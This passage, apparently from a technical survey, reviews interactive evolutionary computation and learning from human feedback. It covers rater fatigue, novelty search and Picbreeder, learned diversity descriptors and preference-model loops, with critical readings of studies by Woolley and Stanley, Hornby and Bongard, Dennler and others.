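Takagi calls human fatigue the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution and gives 10 or 20 generations as the usual maximum. Many later papers cite this figure, but it is a general observation, not the result of an experiment in which people kept judging until their answers got worse. The maximum also depends on how long each generation takes. Twenty generations take 30 minutes if people watch nine ten-second animations per generation, and over an hour if they watch 20. The eye-tracking study of 3D shapes could go well past 20 generations because each took only seconds.

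There is better evidence that the rating scale affects fatigue. Few people can reliably distinguish a 62 from a 63 on a scale of 100, and deciding between them is tiring. In tests that Takagi describes, people were significantly less tired with a coarser scale, and he suggests five or seven levels. Rounding the scores slows evolution, but in simulations the slowdown became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, and most people would have stopped by then.

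Rounding scores to a five-level scale adds little to the errors people already make. Suppose someone's scores for the same agent vary with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. With five levels, each level is 20 points wide, which adds a rounding error with a standard deviation of 20/√12, or about 5.8 points. The combined error is √(10² + 5.8²), or about 11.5 points, only 15% more than before.

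Fatigue is hard to detect because its signs have other explanations. People give agents less feedback as training goes on, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this may be because there is less to correct. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to Minimize User Fatigue in IEC* suggests that when people spend less time looking at each generation, they are either bored or close to finding what they want. Occasionally showing people an obviously bad agent can help distinguish fatigue from satisfaction, because a satisfied person will still reject it, while someone who has stopped paying attention may not.

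Asking more questions is the wrong way to deal with rater fatigue. Bignold and colleagues cite work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a constant stream of questions led some people to "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Asking for three judgements per comparison may therefore produce worse judgements than asking for one.

### When people want different things

Combining several people's judgements reduces the effect of any one person's mistakes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that three or four raters were needed for moderate reliability, and that about nine raised it to 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, where 1 is perfect. Each additional rater helped less. If the raters' errors were independent, doubling the audio raters from nine to 18 would raise reliability only to about 0.89.

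Even reliable averages can be useless if people disagree about the goal. Suppose 60% of players think an alert guard should patrol constantly, and 40% think it should stand still and listen. Collecting a thousand votes instead of ten will measure this split more precisely but won't remove it. If the program breeds from both kinds of guard, it may produce one that stops and starts, which neither group wanted.

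Asking the same person twice also cannot reveal that raters understand a question differently, because each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which might mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. The designer has to ask raters what they mean, and then either write a clearer question or evolve separate agents for the two groups.

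### When a changing standard is a discovery

Drift can also occur because a player has formed a better idea of what they want, since people often start breeding agents without knowing what is possible. A player might first reward guards for turning their heads quickly. Then one guard pauses before turning, as if it had heard something, and the player realises that this looks more alert. They start giving lower scores to the fast-turning guards they liked before. Treating the new scores as errors would keep evolution working towards the player's first, poorly informed idea.

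The same defense applies to the feedback given to the virtual dog. Trainers can sensibly praise a detour when it is an improvement and punish it later, provided the program treats the feedback as a comment on progress. Ji and Chen propose that people likewise reward agents for exploring at first and expect more later, but their plots of inconsistent ratings do not distinguish this change in standards from ordinary mistakes.

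In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues tested whether people's judgements improve with practice. Twenty-five people looked for techniques of social influence, such as pressure or manipulation, in written dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 2.28 possible consequences per dialogue at first and 3.27 at the end, while the non-experts' average hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. The group as a whole also became faster, going from 6.6 minutes per text to 5.9.

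Fatigue could explain the greater speed, but not why the experts also wrote more. Familiarity could explain both, because they had read the same dialogues a few weeks earlier. Agreement between annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the group did not converge on a clear new standard. Markiewicz and colleagues also trained AI models on the early and late labels and tested them on the labels from in between. This test shows whether the change makes a practical difference, but it cannot independently show that the later judgements were better, because the same people produced the test labels.

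For evolved agents, a few checks would help to tell discovery from error:

- Mix old and new agents, hide which is which and ask for fresh ratings. A person with a new standard should apply it to both groups and give similar answers when asked again.
- Repeat some of the ratings after a break. If the change came from fatigue, it should disappear, whereas a discovery should last.
- Ask what the person now looks for, then have someone else rate the agents from that description. If the two sets of ratings match, the new standard is something other people can see.
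- Show the person their earlier choices. Someone who has discovered something will usually want to correct them.

These checks cannot prove that the new standard is better. A person might consistently prefer a flashy guard that is worse at guarding. When there is an outside measure, such as how often intruders get past, the designer can check whether agents chosen by the new standard do better on it.

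### Simulated judges

Testing a method on people is slow, so researchers often use simulated judges. A simulated judge adds a random error to each agent's true quality and picks the agent with the higher result. If every error is independent, the simulation includes only the kind of error that repeated comparisons can average out.

In the knockout, a simulated judge who is right with probability 0.75 each time finds the best agent 42% of the time with single judgements and 60% of the time with a majority of three. A person might also be right about three-quarters of pairs but give the same answer every time they see a pair, perhaps because they always overlook the same detail. For that person, three judgements are no better than one, so the chance stays at about 42%. Both judges would look equally accurate in a test that asked each question once.

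The difference between random and consistent errors grows over many generations. Suppose random errors shift the population by a typical distance of 2 in a random direction each generation. After 25 generations, they typically add up to 2 × √25 = 10, because many cancel out. A constant bias of 1 per generation adds up to 25. A method can therefore work well despite large random errors in a simulation and still fail with a real person whose errors are smaller but consistent.

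Takagi reports simulations in which realistic fluctuations, based on measurements of people, had little effect on the search. An earlier paper by Takagi, also called *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, gives a plausible reason. People often look for any of several good designs, such as ideas for next year's car, so evolution only has to reach the right general area. This is a good argument for fluctuations around a fixed goal, but having several acceptable designs helps less if the goal drifts or a consistent bias keeps steering the search away from them.

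Simulated judges also do not get tired. Takagi describes a method that found good solutions faster on seven standard mathematical test problems, which should have saved people effort. It did not significantly reduce fatigue in a test with real users, but that test covered only one task, drawing faces.

A simulation also doesn't show how the form of the question changes people's accuracy. Before Bignold and colleagues' experiment, Griffith and colleagues had used a simulated person to compare evaluations with suggestions, and found that suggestions usually helped the agent more. The simulation could measure how useful each kind of advice was to the agent, but it couldn't show that real people would be nearly twice as accurate when making suggestions as when giving evaluations.

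Bignold and colleagues plan to build simulated users that behave like the people in their study. A realistic simulated judge of evolved agents would need to react late, repeat some of its mistakes, score each agent relative to earlier ones and eventually stop answering. Researchers would have to measure each of these behaviors in people, preferably in more than one game, because the effect of a late answer in Mountain Car depends heavily on how rarely the correct direction changes.

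## Extending the search between human choices

A person who tires after 20 generations has seen only a few hundred controllers, far fewer than a computer can try in the same time. To extend the search, designers can have the computer search by itself between the person's choices, or let other people continue breeding from where the first person stopped. Either way, a person or the computer must choose which agents to keep, but the agents that lead to a good solution do not always look promising.

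### Dead ends close to the goal

Suppose a robot has to drive through a maze, and its fitness depends on how close it is to the goal when time runs out. One corridor leads towards the goal but stops at a wall ten units short of it. The only open route first leads away from the goal. A robot that drives into the dead end finishes ten units from the goal, while one that has just found the open route finishes 80 units away. Selection keeps the first robot and discards the second. The first robot's descendants keep ending up at the wall, because any that turn back score worse. The maze is therefore a deceptive task, meaning that selecting for higher fitness leads the search away from the solution.

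*A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014) used two mazes of this kind, one medium and one hard. The robot has six sensors that detect walls and four that indicate the general direction of the goal, but it cannot see the whole maze. Its network controls its speed and turning. When NEAT evolved these networks for closeness to the goal, only 4 of 30 runs solved the hard maze within 250,000 trials.

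A designer could avoid the trap by rewarding progress along the open route, but would have to know the route in advance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because closeness to the goal is then a less useful guide.

### Rewarding behaviour for being different

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, leaves the goal out of the scoring. It rewards a controller for behaving differently from earlier ones:

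novelty of x = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances between behaviour x and the k behaviours most similar to it. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the point where it ends up. The 2014 study set k to 15, but this example uses 3. If a robot stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is 2. If another gets stuck in an unexplored corner, 20, 24 and 31 units from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is 25, and it is more likely to breed even if it is further from the goal. The program also keeps an archive of behaviours that were novel when they appeared, so robots gain little by returning to places the population has left.

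A great many networks produce the same behaviour, so novelty search does not amount to trying everything. Once the population has used up simple behaviours, such as spinning on the spot or driving into the nearest corner, only networks that do something else earn a reward. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) recounts that novelty search significantly outperformed goal-based search on both mazes and two-legged walking. It also lists later successes on deceptive tasks for quality-diversity algorithms, which collect many different behaviours and keep a good example of each.

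The result depends heavily on how the designer describes behaviour. Final position works well in a maze because the task is to reach a particular place, so the description strongly guides the search even though the score does not depend on the goal. If the description were average speed, novelty search would collect fast and slow robots and might never explore the maze. For guards, final position would be nearly useless because two guards that finished at the same post would count as identical, even if one watched the door and the other faced the wall.

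Adding detail to the description can also cause problems. A robot in the maze has 400 time steps, so recording its position at every step would give 800 numbers, and the robot could count as new just by wobbling differently. Woolley and Stanley warn that novelty search can get lost in very large spaces, and they wanted a person to guide it.

### Twelve trails and three operations

Their program shows the user 12 robots at a time, each as a trail through the maze. The user selects one or more promising robots and then chooses an operation:

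- Step produces ordinary offspring by crossover and mutation.
- Novelty makes 250 variants of the selected robots and runs novelty search in the background. It stops when it has found at least 12 behaviours that are new compared with everything so far in the session, and shows the most novel first.
- Optimise evolves the selected robots for closeness to the goal until one succeeds or the user stops it.

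Six people used this system, each evolving five solutions to each maze. Another five people each made six runs per maze without the Novelty operation. The table shows the average number of trials to a solution over 30 runs.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with Novelty | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without Novelty | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
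| Closeness to the goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The saving in human effort was even larger. On the medium maze, people needed an average of 30.1 operations with Novelty and 148.8 without it. On the hard maze, the averages were 32.0 and 1,179.5. Thirty-two screens of 12 robots show 384 behaviours, about 5% of the 7,481 trials, so the computer ran the rest without showing them to people. Including thinking time, a solution took about five minutes on the medium maze and seven on the hard one. Novelty search alone took 3.5 times as long on the hard maze.

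People mostly used Novelty early and Optimise at the end, once they had a robot that nearly worked. This makes sense because closeness to the goal is no longer deceptive when no dead ends remain between the robot and the goal.

The trails also helped because they let a user see a robot's whole trial at a glance, whereas the Super Mario users had to watch animations. A trail would be much less informative for behaviour that depends on timing, such as a guard's pause before it turns its head.

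### Did the users win because they could see the maze?

The users could see the route to the goal and the robots could not, which looks like an unfair advantage over the automatic methods. To test this, Woolley and Stanley gave a fitness function the same information. They placed invisible waypoints along the correct route and scored each robot by

fitness = n + (1 − d)

where n is the number of waypoints it has reached and d is the remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A robot that has passed three waypoints and has 40% of the next gap left scores 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. This search needed 22,594 trials on the medium maze and 26,954 on the hard one, about as many as novelty search and over three times as many as people with the Novelty operation.

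Woolley and Stanley also argue that the robot that gets furthest through the maze is not always the best one to breed from, because it may rely on a clumsy method that its descendants cannot improve. People notice unnecessary loops or jerky turns and avoid selecting robots that make them, although they would struggle to express this judgment as a formula.

Knowing the route helps but does not explain the whole improvement. On the hard maze, the waypoint formula turned a search that usually failed into one that worked. People who could see the route but did not have Novelty did about as well, with 24,447 trials. The large improvement came when people could both see the route and ask for new behaviours.

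That leaves open whether Novelty would help a person who does not know what the next step looks like. In the maze, the user can see which corner the robot must turn next and pick out the one robot in 12 that turns it. Someone breeding an alert guard cannot see the next step in this way. Woolley and Stanley suggest, but did not test, that people would have similar insight into two-legged walking and might see promise in how a robot swings its legs even if it falls over.

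### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison between people with and without the Novelty operation matters most, because both groups could see the maze. However, the groups also differed in other ways. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, did not include this comparison.

When users had Novelty, the setting for the size of weight changes in Step was 0.1, which produces offspring similar to their parents. For the group without Novelty, it was 0.8, to match the automatic searches. This group therefore had a harder time refining a robot that almost got round a corner, since the robot's offspring were more likely to lose the skill. Step made up 95.6% of the group's operations on the hard maze, so the setting affected nearly everything they did. Larger changes also create more variety, which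 could have helped them. Only a run with matching settings could show which effect was stronger.

The number of people was also small. Only five people did the 30 runs without Novelty, so if two of them were slow, they would account for 12 of those runs. The published p-values for this comparison cannot be right. Woolley and Stanley report values below 0.000001 for the medium maze and below 0.00001 for the hard one, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.03 and 0.001. Even these figures treat all 30 runs as independent, although each person did six.

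The average of 1,179.5 operations is also a poor guide to a typical run. The standard deviation was 1,837.9, so a few extremely long runs must have raised the average. Novelty probably saved people work, particularly on the hard maze, but a typical user's saving may have been much smaller than the ratio of 37 to 1.

The six people with Novelty already knew about novelty search and evolutionary algorithms, so they had a good idea of when to use each operation. Game players would have to learn this. The Optimise operation also needs a fitness function, and designers lack one for a quality such as alertness, so users would have to do the final refinement by eye.

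### Passing agents from one person to the next

Picbreeder extended the search beyond one person's limit by letting others continue it. A visitor repeatedly chose from 15 images and could publish the result, which anyone else could then breed further. The site ran from 2008 to about 2016. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used a data set of 9,758 images published on the site, with their complete ancestry.

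The best-known image is a skull that emerged after 74 generations, several times more than one person usually completes in a session. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People chose those images because they liked them, not because they were trying to make a skull, and the skull's features developed from those shapes.

Passing images from one person to the next lets a search outlast any one person's patience, but it also brings in people with different tastes, and the two effects cannot be separated in Picbreeder's history. Earle and colleagues varied taste alone by replacing the visitors with a vision-language model and changing how many personalities its instructions described, while keeping every run at 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. They measured the visual spread of the finished images, which was 0.614 with no assigned personality, 0.605 with ten and 0.665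 with 1,000, compared with 0.681 for the human archive.

Ten personalities did not help, apparently because each kept returning to its own earlier work. One, looking for the red of terracotta, published many almost identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent rarely came across its own images, so it had to start from someone else's. This supports the idea that differences in taste matter, at least among artificial users. However, between 10% and 20% of the images in those runs were unreadable patterns, and Earle and colleagues still found the human archive more evocative and diverse.

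Games have also used Picbreeder's method. *Infinite Art Gallery* describes a first-person game that keeps evolving new paintings and sculptures for the player to explore. Controllers would be harder to share this way, because a visitor would have to watch each one play before choosing a starting point.

### Turning the images into targets

Picbreeder users reached a skull in 74 generations without looking for one. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether an automatic search could reach six Picbreeder images when given each as a target. The search used the same kind of networks and the same version of NEAT as Picbreeder.

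The fitness function compared each image with the target on the brightness of each pixel and the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Each of these features had an error of 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, where x was its difference from the target, and fitness was 1 minus the square of the average error. If every feature is off by 0.1, the average error is 0.39 and the fitness is 0.85. Fitness falls to 0.60 if they are all off by 0.2. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75 within 30,000 generations.

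| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections, original and re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 and – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 and – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 and – |

Each failed run of the automatic search tried 4.5 million images, at 150 per generation. The skull's own lineage took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 in total.

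A poor fitness function does not seem to explain the failures. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple shape, so that evolution had to find only five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also point out that the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye. A more accurate measure of similarity would have penalised those ancestors even more. Matching the target is therefore a deceptive task, however accurately similarity is measured.

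A better objection concerns how Woolley and Stanley chose the targets. Picbreeder's users would have been happy with thousands of other images, whereas the automatic search had to find one particular skull. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that Picbreeder produced the skull only once, but reply that its real achievement is consistently producing interesting images. They add that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the same skull again from scratch, and that people who arrive wanting a specific image often get frustrated.

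This weakens a conclusion the researchers drew in 2014, that the failed runs suggest people are uniquely good at recognising promising intermediate steps. The experiment compared a search without a target to a search with one. To compare people with a program, the researchers would have had to give both the same target, or let both look for anything interesting.

Later work also shows that the failure depends on the search method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* reports that gradient descent can reproduce the skull almost perfectly, even though its target is also the finished image. But the networks differ inside. The evolved one tends to keep each feature of the image in a separate part, while the gradient-trained one scatters and mixes them. Changing individual weights produced more meaningful variations in the evolved network. A gradient-trained skull may therefore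 be a worse parent for further breeding, although it looks the same.

A designer evolving game characters can hold on to a goal too firmly. For example, rejecting every guard that does not yet look alert may eliminate the ancestors of one that would. Keeping a few guards because they do something interesting takes little effort, and the designer can return to them if the main line stops improving.

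### Learning which behaviours are different

Novelty search still needs a description of behaviour, and writing one can be as hard as writing a fitness function. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the strategy game StarCraft as an example where even experts struggle to do so. Its method, DivHF, learns the description from people's answers about which behaviours resemble each other.

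The program shows a person three behaviours and asks which two are most alike and which two are most different. The answers put the three possible pairs in order. There are six such orders, so one question can provide up to 2.6 bits of information. A neural network then reads the recording of each behaviour and summarises it in a few numbers. If behaviours 1 and 2 are the most alike and 1 and 3 the most different, training increases the probability

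P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(s₁₂ − s₁₃)))

where s₁₂ and s₁₃ measure how similar the summaries are, and λ sets how strongly the difference counts. With λ at 5 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, P is 95%. This is the choice model from the previous section, applied to resemblance instead of quality. The summaries then serve as the description of behaviour for novelty search or a quality-diversity algorithm.

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots, using a program in place of the person. The program compared robots by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and it answered 25,000 questions without a mistake. The table shows how often the learned description put all three pairs in the right order. Guessing would do this 17% of the time. The last column compares the evolved collections of robots by the total fitness of the best robot of each kind, as a share of the total reached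 with the true description.

| Robot | Right order, DivHF | Right order, no feedback | Share of the best possible total, DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 56.3% | 17.1% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 65.5% | 24.6% | 50% |
| Ant | 71.9% | 36.5% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 31.2% | 25.1% | 48% |

The feedback clearly improved the descriptions for three of the robots, but the collections were still far worse than those produced with the true description. More accurate descriptions also did not always produce better collections. For HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF got only 34.7% of the orders right, yet its total was 60% higher than the full version's. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), which presents a similar method, found that accuracy and results generally rise together and proposes using accuracy to check whether the program has enough feedback. The HalfCheetah result suggests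 that this check is not always reliable.

The number of questions is a more immediate problem. If watching three behaviours takes 30 seconds, 25,000 questions would take about 208 hours, but Wang and colleagues found that asking too few made the description worse. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* avoided this work in its image experiments by having a trained model answer in place of people.

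Wang and colleagues suggest that players could tell a program which of their computer-controlled partners behave alike, but they did not test their method, DivHF, in a game. Real players would also contradict themselves and one another, so before collecting thousands of answers, a designer could show several players the same few groups of three partners and check whether their answers agree.

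## Predicting and pooling human preferences

A person tires after watching a few hundred controllers, but their judgements may be enough for a program to predict what they would think of thousands more. A preference model makes these predictions. It is usually a weighted sum or a small neural network, which the program fits to the person's past judgements and then uses as a fitness function. The loop has five steps:

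1. The program shows the person a few controllers and records which ones they prefer.
2. It fits the preference model to all the answers so far.
3. It evolves new controllers for many generations, using the model's scores as fitness. The person sees none of this.
4. It picks a few of the results to show the person, usually ones that score well, look different from one another or leave the model uncertain.
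5. The person judges them, and the program goes back to step 2 with the new answers.

The computer still has to run every controller in the game to see what it does, so the model saves only the person's time.

### Fitting the model to comparisons

A preference model normally scores each agent using a few measurements of its behaviour, called features. The choice model described earlier, with s set to 1, then converts the difference between the scores of agents A and B into P, the probability that the person will prefer A.

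The loss for one comparison measures how far the prediction was from the answer:

loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

Here y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

When the score is a weighted sum of features, each training step is simple:

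change in weight = learning rate × (y − P) × (A's feature − B's feature)

For example, suppose the only feature of a guard is how many times it turns its head in ten seconds, and the weight starts at 0. The person prefers a guard that turns its head three times to one that turns it once. The model had given this choice a probability of 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. After more answers like this, it might reach 0.6. The model would then give the first guard a 77% chance of being preferred.

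### How evolution finds the model's mistakes

Every guard the person has seen turned its head between zero and three times, and the person preferred those that turned it more. The model extends this trend indefinitely. Evolution favours the highest predicted score and soon produces a guard that turns its head 12 times in ten seconds. The model gives this guard 7.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the best guard the person has seen, but to the person it looks broken. The model was right about all the earlier guards, but it failed here because evolution produced behaviour unlike the behaviour the model was fitted to.

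When the program shows this guard next to one that turns its head three times, the person picks the other one. The model had given this guard an over 99% chance of being picked, so the correction is large: 0.1 × (0 − 0.996) × 9, or about −0.9. The weight falls from 0.6 to −0.3, and the model now gives its highest scores to guards that never move their heads. With only this feature, a weighted sum can reward more turning or less turning, but rewarding a moderate amount requires hidden nodes or a second feature, such as the square of the number of turns.

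Fitness functions have the same weakness. In *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, Powers, Pell and Bongard give the example of simulated robots rewarded for how high they jump. Evolution might produce controllers that make the physics simulation unstable and fling parts of the robot into the air. A designer who sees this can rewrite the fitness function, whereas a preference model changes only after the person has rejected enough examples.

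Even if a model has no systematic error, its scores for the agents it ranks highest will be too high on average. Suppose 1,000 controllers are equally good, and the model's scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top controller's score will be about 3.2 too high on average, compared with about 1.6 for 12 controllers. A longer search between questions therefore finds larger errors as well as better agents, which is a good reason to include the highest-scoring agents among those the person sees.

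Some systems fit several models of a person's preferences and ask the person about agents on which the models disagree. This catches errors that differ between models, but three models fitted to the same slow-moving guards might all give a high score to the one that turns its head 12 times.

### The Approximate User

In *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, Hornby and Bongard (2012) tested the loop with a system called The Approximate User. It evolved line drawings, which are much simpler than controllers. The task was to make a square from four connected lines or an equilateral triangle from three. A simulated user scored each drawing with a formula and selected the best one on the screen, along with up to two others that scored within 10% of it. The program showed 15 drawings at a time and evolved a population of 75 for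 25 generations between screens.

The program gets extra training data by assuming that preferences are transitive. If a drawing beats 14 others and then loses to a new one on the next screen, the program infers that the new one would also beat those 14, so one answer produces 15 comparisons.

Hornby and Bongard compared two kinds of model. A comparator takes the features of two drawings and predicts which one the user prefers. A score predictor gives each drawing a score. To get scores for training, the program sorts the drawings into layers. It puts all the drawings that have never lost into the top layer, sets them aside, puts those that are now unbeaten into the next layer, and so on. The table shows how many of 250 runs reached each standard, and the average number of screens the successful runs needed.

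| Standard | No model | Score predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 80% of a perfect score | 89.6%, 32 screens | 87.6%, 31 screens | 96.8%, 16 screens |
| Square, 95% | 44.0%, 63 screens | 70.4%, 43 screens | 96.4%, 23 screens |
| Square, 99% | 2.8%, 69 screens | 45.6%, 46 screens | 83.6%, 25 screens |
| Triangle, 99% | 69.6%, 57 screens | 99.6%, 13 screens | 100%, 9 screens |

The comparator saved the most work. For a nearly perfect square, it cut the number of screens from 63 to 23, only slightly more than the 10 or 20 generations that people usually tolerate. The score predictor was no better than plain interactive evolution at producing a rough square. This may be because the layers rank all unbeaten drawings equally, so a drawing that won against a poor first screen can share the top layer with one that won against a much better screen later.

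The features also suited the task unusually well. The simulated user judged a drawing by its relative side lengths, its angles and the gap between its two ends, and the model received all of these except the gap. Hornby and Bongard stress that the two sets of features were different, but four equal sides with three right angles in the same direction always make a closed square, so the model had enough information to identify a square. There is no comparable list of measurements for judging whether a guard seems alert.

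### When answers contain mistakes

The simulated user also never made a mistake. With a real person, transitivity could turn one slip into 15 wrong comparisons.

Powers and colleagues measured how much such slips matter in a related system, which calculates fitness from comparisons without predicting any. The program stores solutions in a branching tree. A new solution starts at the top, and a judge compares it with each solution it meets. It moves right if it is better and left if it is worse, until it reaches an empty place. Its fitness depends on where it ends up.

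They tried this with 13 search methods on 24 mathematical test functions, using simulated judges. When the judge was always right, the search methods did at least as well with the tree as with the true function in all but 12 of the 312 combinations. When the judge was right 95% of the time, using the tree gave significantly worse results in 34% of the combinations and significantly better results in only two.

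The reason is probably that the tree never rechecks an answer. Each run tried 5,000 solutions, which would fill about 12 levels of a balanced tree. If each comparison has a 95% chance of being right, a solution has only a 54% chance of getting through 12 of them without an error. Real people may be right only 75% or 80% of the time.

A fitted preference model should be less affected by mistaken answers than a balanced tree, because each of its weights depends on many answers and random mistakes partly cancel out. It also needs far fewer answers. Placing 5,000 solutions in a balanced tree takes more than 50,000 comparisons.

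### Adding a fitness function

If part of the goal is measurable, the program can combine the preference model with an ordinary fitness function. In their project report, Hornby and Bongard describe doing this in 2013 with a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk round a wall to reach a target. The task is deceptive, because robots rewarded for getting closer to the target stop at the wall. The neural network that controlled the robot had 44 weights and no hidden nodes. The combination solved the task faster than either the fitness function or the preference model alone.

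A program again took the place of the person. In the version they built in 2014 with Bernatskiy, it compared two robots and preferred the one further to the right halfway through the trial. The robots' fitness was

fitness = task score × predicted preference

The task score and the predicted preference both lie between 0 and 1. A robot stuck at the wall might have a task score of 0.88 and a predicted preference of 0.3, for a fitness of 0.26. Another robot, walking towards the right-hand end of the wall, might have a task score of 0.80 and a predicted preference of 0.7, for a fitness of 0.56. The judge's preference for the right gets the robots round the wall, and the task score guides them from there to the target.

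Multiplying the predicted preference by the task score also limits how far evolution can exploit the preference model. A robot with a perfect predicted preference but a task score of 0.2 has a fitness of 0.2. This protection is unavailable when the whole goal is a matter of judgement.

As with the drawings, the model had very convenient features. It received sensor readings from halfway through each robot's trial, the exact moment that determined the judge's preference. Hornby and Bongard acknowledge that choosing such features is difficult in general, and they did not try to solve that problem.

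### Choosing what to show the person

The agents on which feedback would most improve the preference model are often not the ones a person wants to watch. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CMA-ES-IG, an algorithm that aims to choose examples that are both informative and appealing. It evolves robot movements rather than a neural network's weights. In the tests on real robots, a separate network had already summarised each movement in a large recorded collection as four or six numbers. The algorithm searches for the combination of numbers that the person likes best, and its preference model is a weighted sum of the same numbers.

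The person ranks a few movements at a time. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best movement, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of picking movement i, with reward r_i, is

P(i) = exp(r_i) / sum of exp(r) over the movements that remain

If three movements have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person will rank them correctly with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, this falls to 0.19, barely better than the 0.17 they would get by guessing. The program therefore learns little from rankings of movements with nearly equal rewards.

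CMA-ES-IG combines two existing methods with opposite faults. Infogain shows the person the movements whose ranking would give the model the most information. It picks movements that are very different but have about the same predicted reward, because the model cannot rank these itself. These movements remain mediocre even as the model becomes accurate, so the person sees no progress. CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method, samples movements at random around a central point. It then moves the centre towards the samples the person ranked highest and spreads later samples further in directions that have worked. The movements improve but tend to look alike. CMA-ES-IG takes many samples as CMA-ES does, sorts them into clusters and shows the person the centre of each cluster.

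Dennler and colleagues first compared the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. The table shows how closely the model's weights matched the user's true weights, averaged over the session. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Number of features | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Infogain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
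| 32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

CMA-ES-IG showed users better options than the other methods at every size, even when its model was the least accurate. Infogain also became slow. With 32 features, it took over six seconds to choose the next four options, while CMA-ES-IG took about five milliseconds.

In four more simulated tasks with four features each, Infogain's model was the most accurate every time. Dennler and colleagues say that CMA-ES-IG stayed within 0.03 of the other methods on all four, but their figures for designing a robot's voice contradict this. Users would have lost 0.082 in reward on average by choosing the voice that CMA-ES-IG's model rated highest, compared with 0.017 for Infogain's.

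They then tested the methods with 14 people, who taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. Each person used all three methods. On scales from 0 to 8, participants gave CMA-ES-IG 5.2 for adapting to their feedback and 5.5 for ease of use, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 for CMA-ES and 4.5 and 5.1 for Infogain. CMA-ES-IG's leads were all significant except its lead over Infogain in ease of use. Participants also ranked it as the method they would most like to use.

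As in Karpov and colleagues' study, people may have rated how pleasant the process was rather than whether the robot ended up doing what they wanted. A stronger test would have shown people the final movements from all three methods, unlabeled, and asked them to choose. The robots also chose from 1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures that researchers had collected beforehand, so the study provides little evidence about starting with agents that cannot yet do the task.

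### Returning to the person during evolution

In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters that the program alternates between asking questions and evolving. Their method, PASTEL, evolves decision trees, which control an agent through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the pole leaning right?" Each answer leads to another test or to an action. People can read a tree, so they can have preferences about the tree itself as well as its results. The preference model is a weighted sum of four features: the reward the tree earns in the task, its number of levels, its number of endpoints, and whether it uses a particular input or action.

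PASTEL keeps three estimates of the person's weights and evolves a separate population of trees for each. Before asking a question, it discards any tree that is no better than another on any feature and worse on at least one, because the person's answer would be too predictable. It then picks the pair of remaining trees for which the two possible answers would change the estimates in the most different directions. After the person answers, it updates all three estimates with the training step given earlier and evolves the trees again.

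Milani and colleagues tested it on 35 simulated sets of preferences. The program could ask 20 questions in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 40 in PotholeWorld, where the agent changes lanes to avoid potholes. A score of 1 means that the final tree suited the user as well as the best tree that evolution could find when given the true preferences.

| Version of PASTEL | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
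|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Questions chosen at random | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| No trees discarded before questions | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| No evolution, only the initial trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
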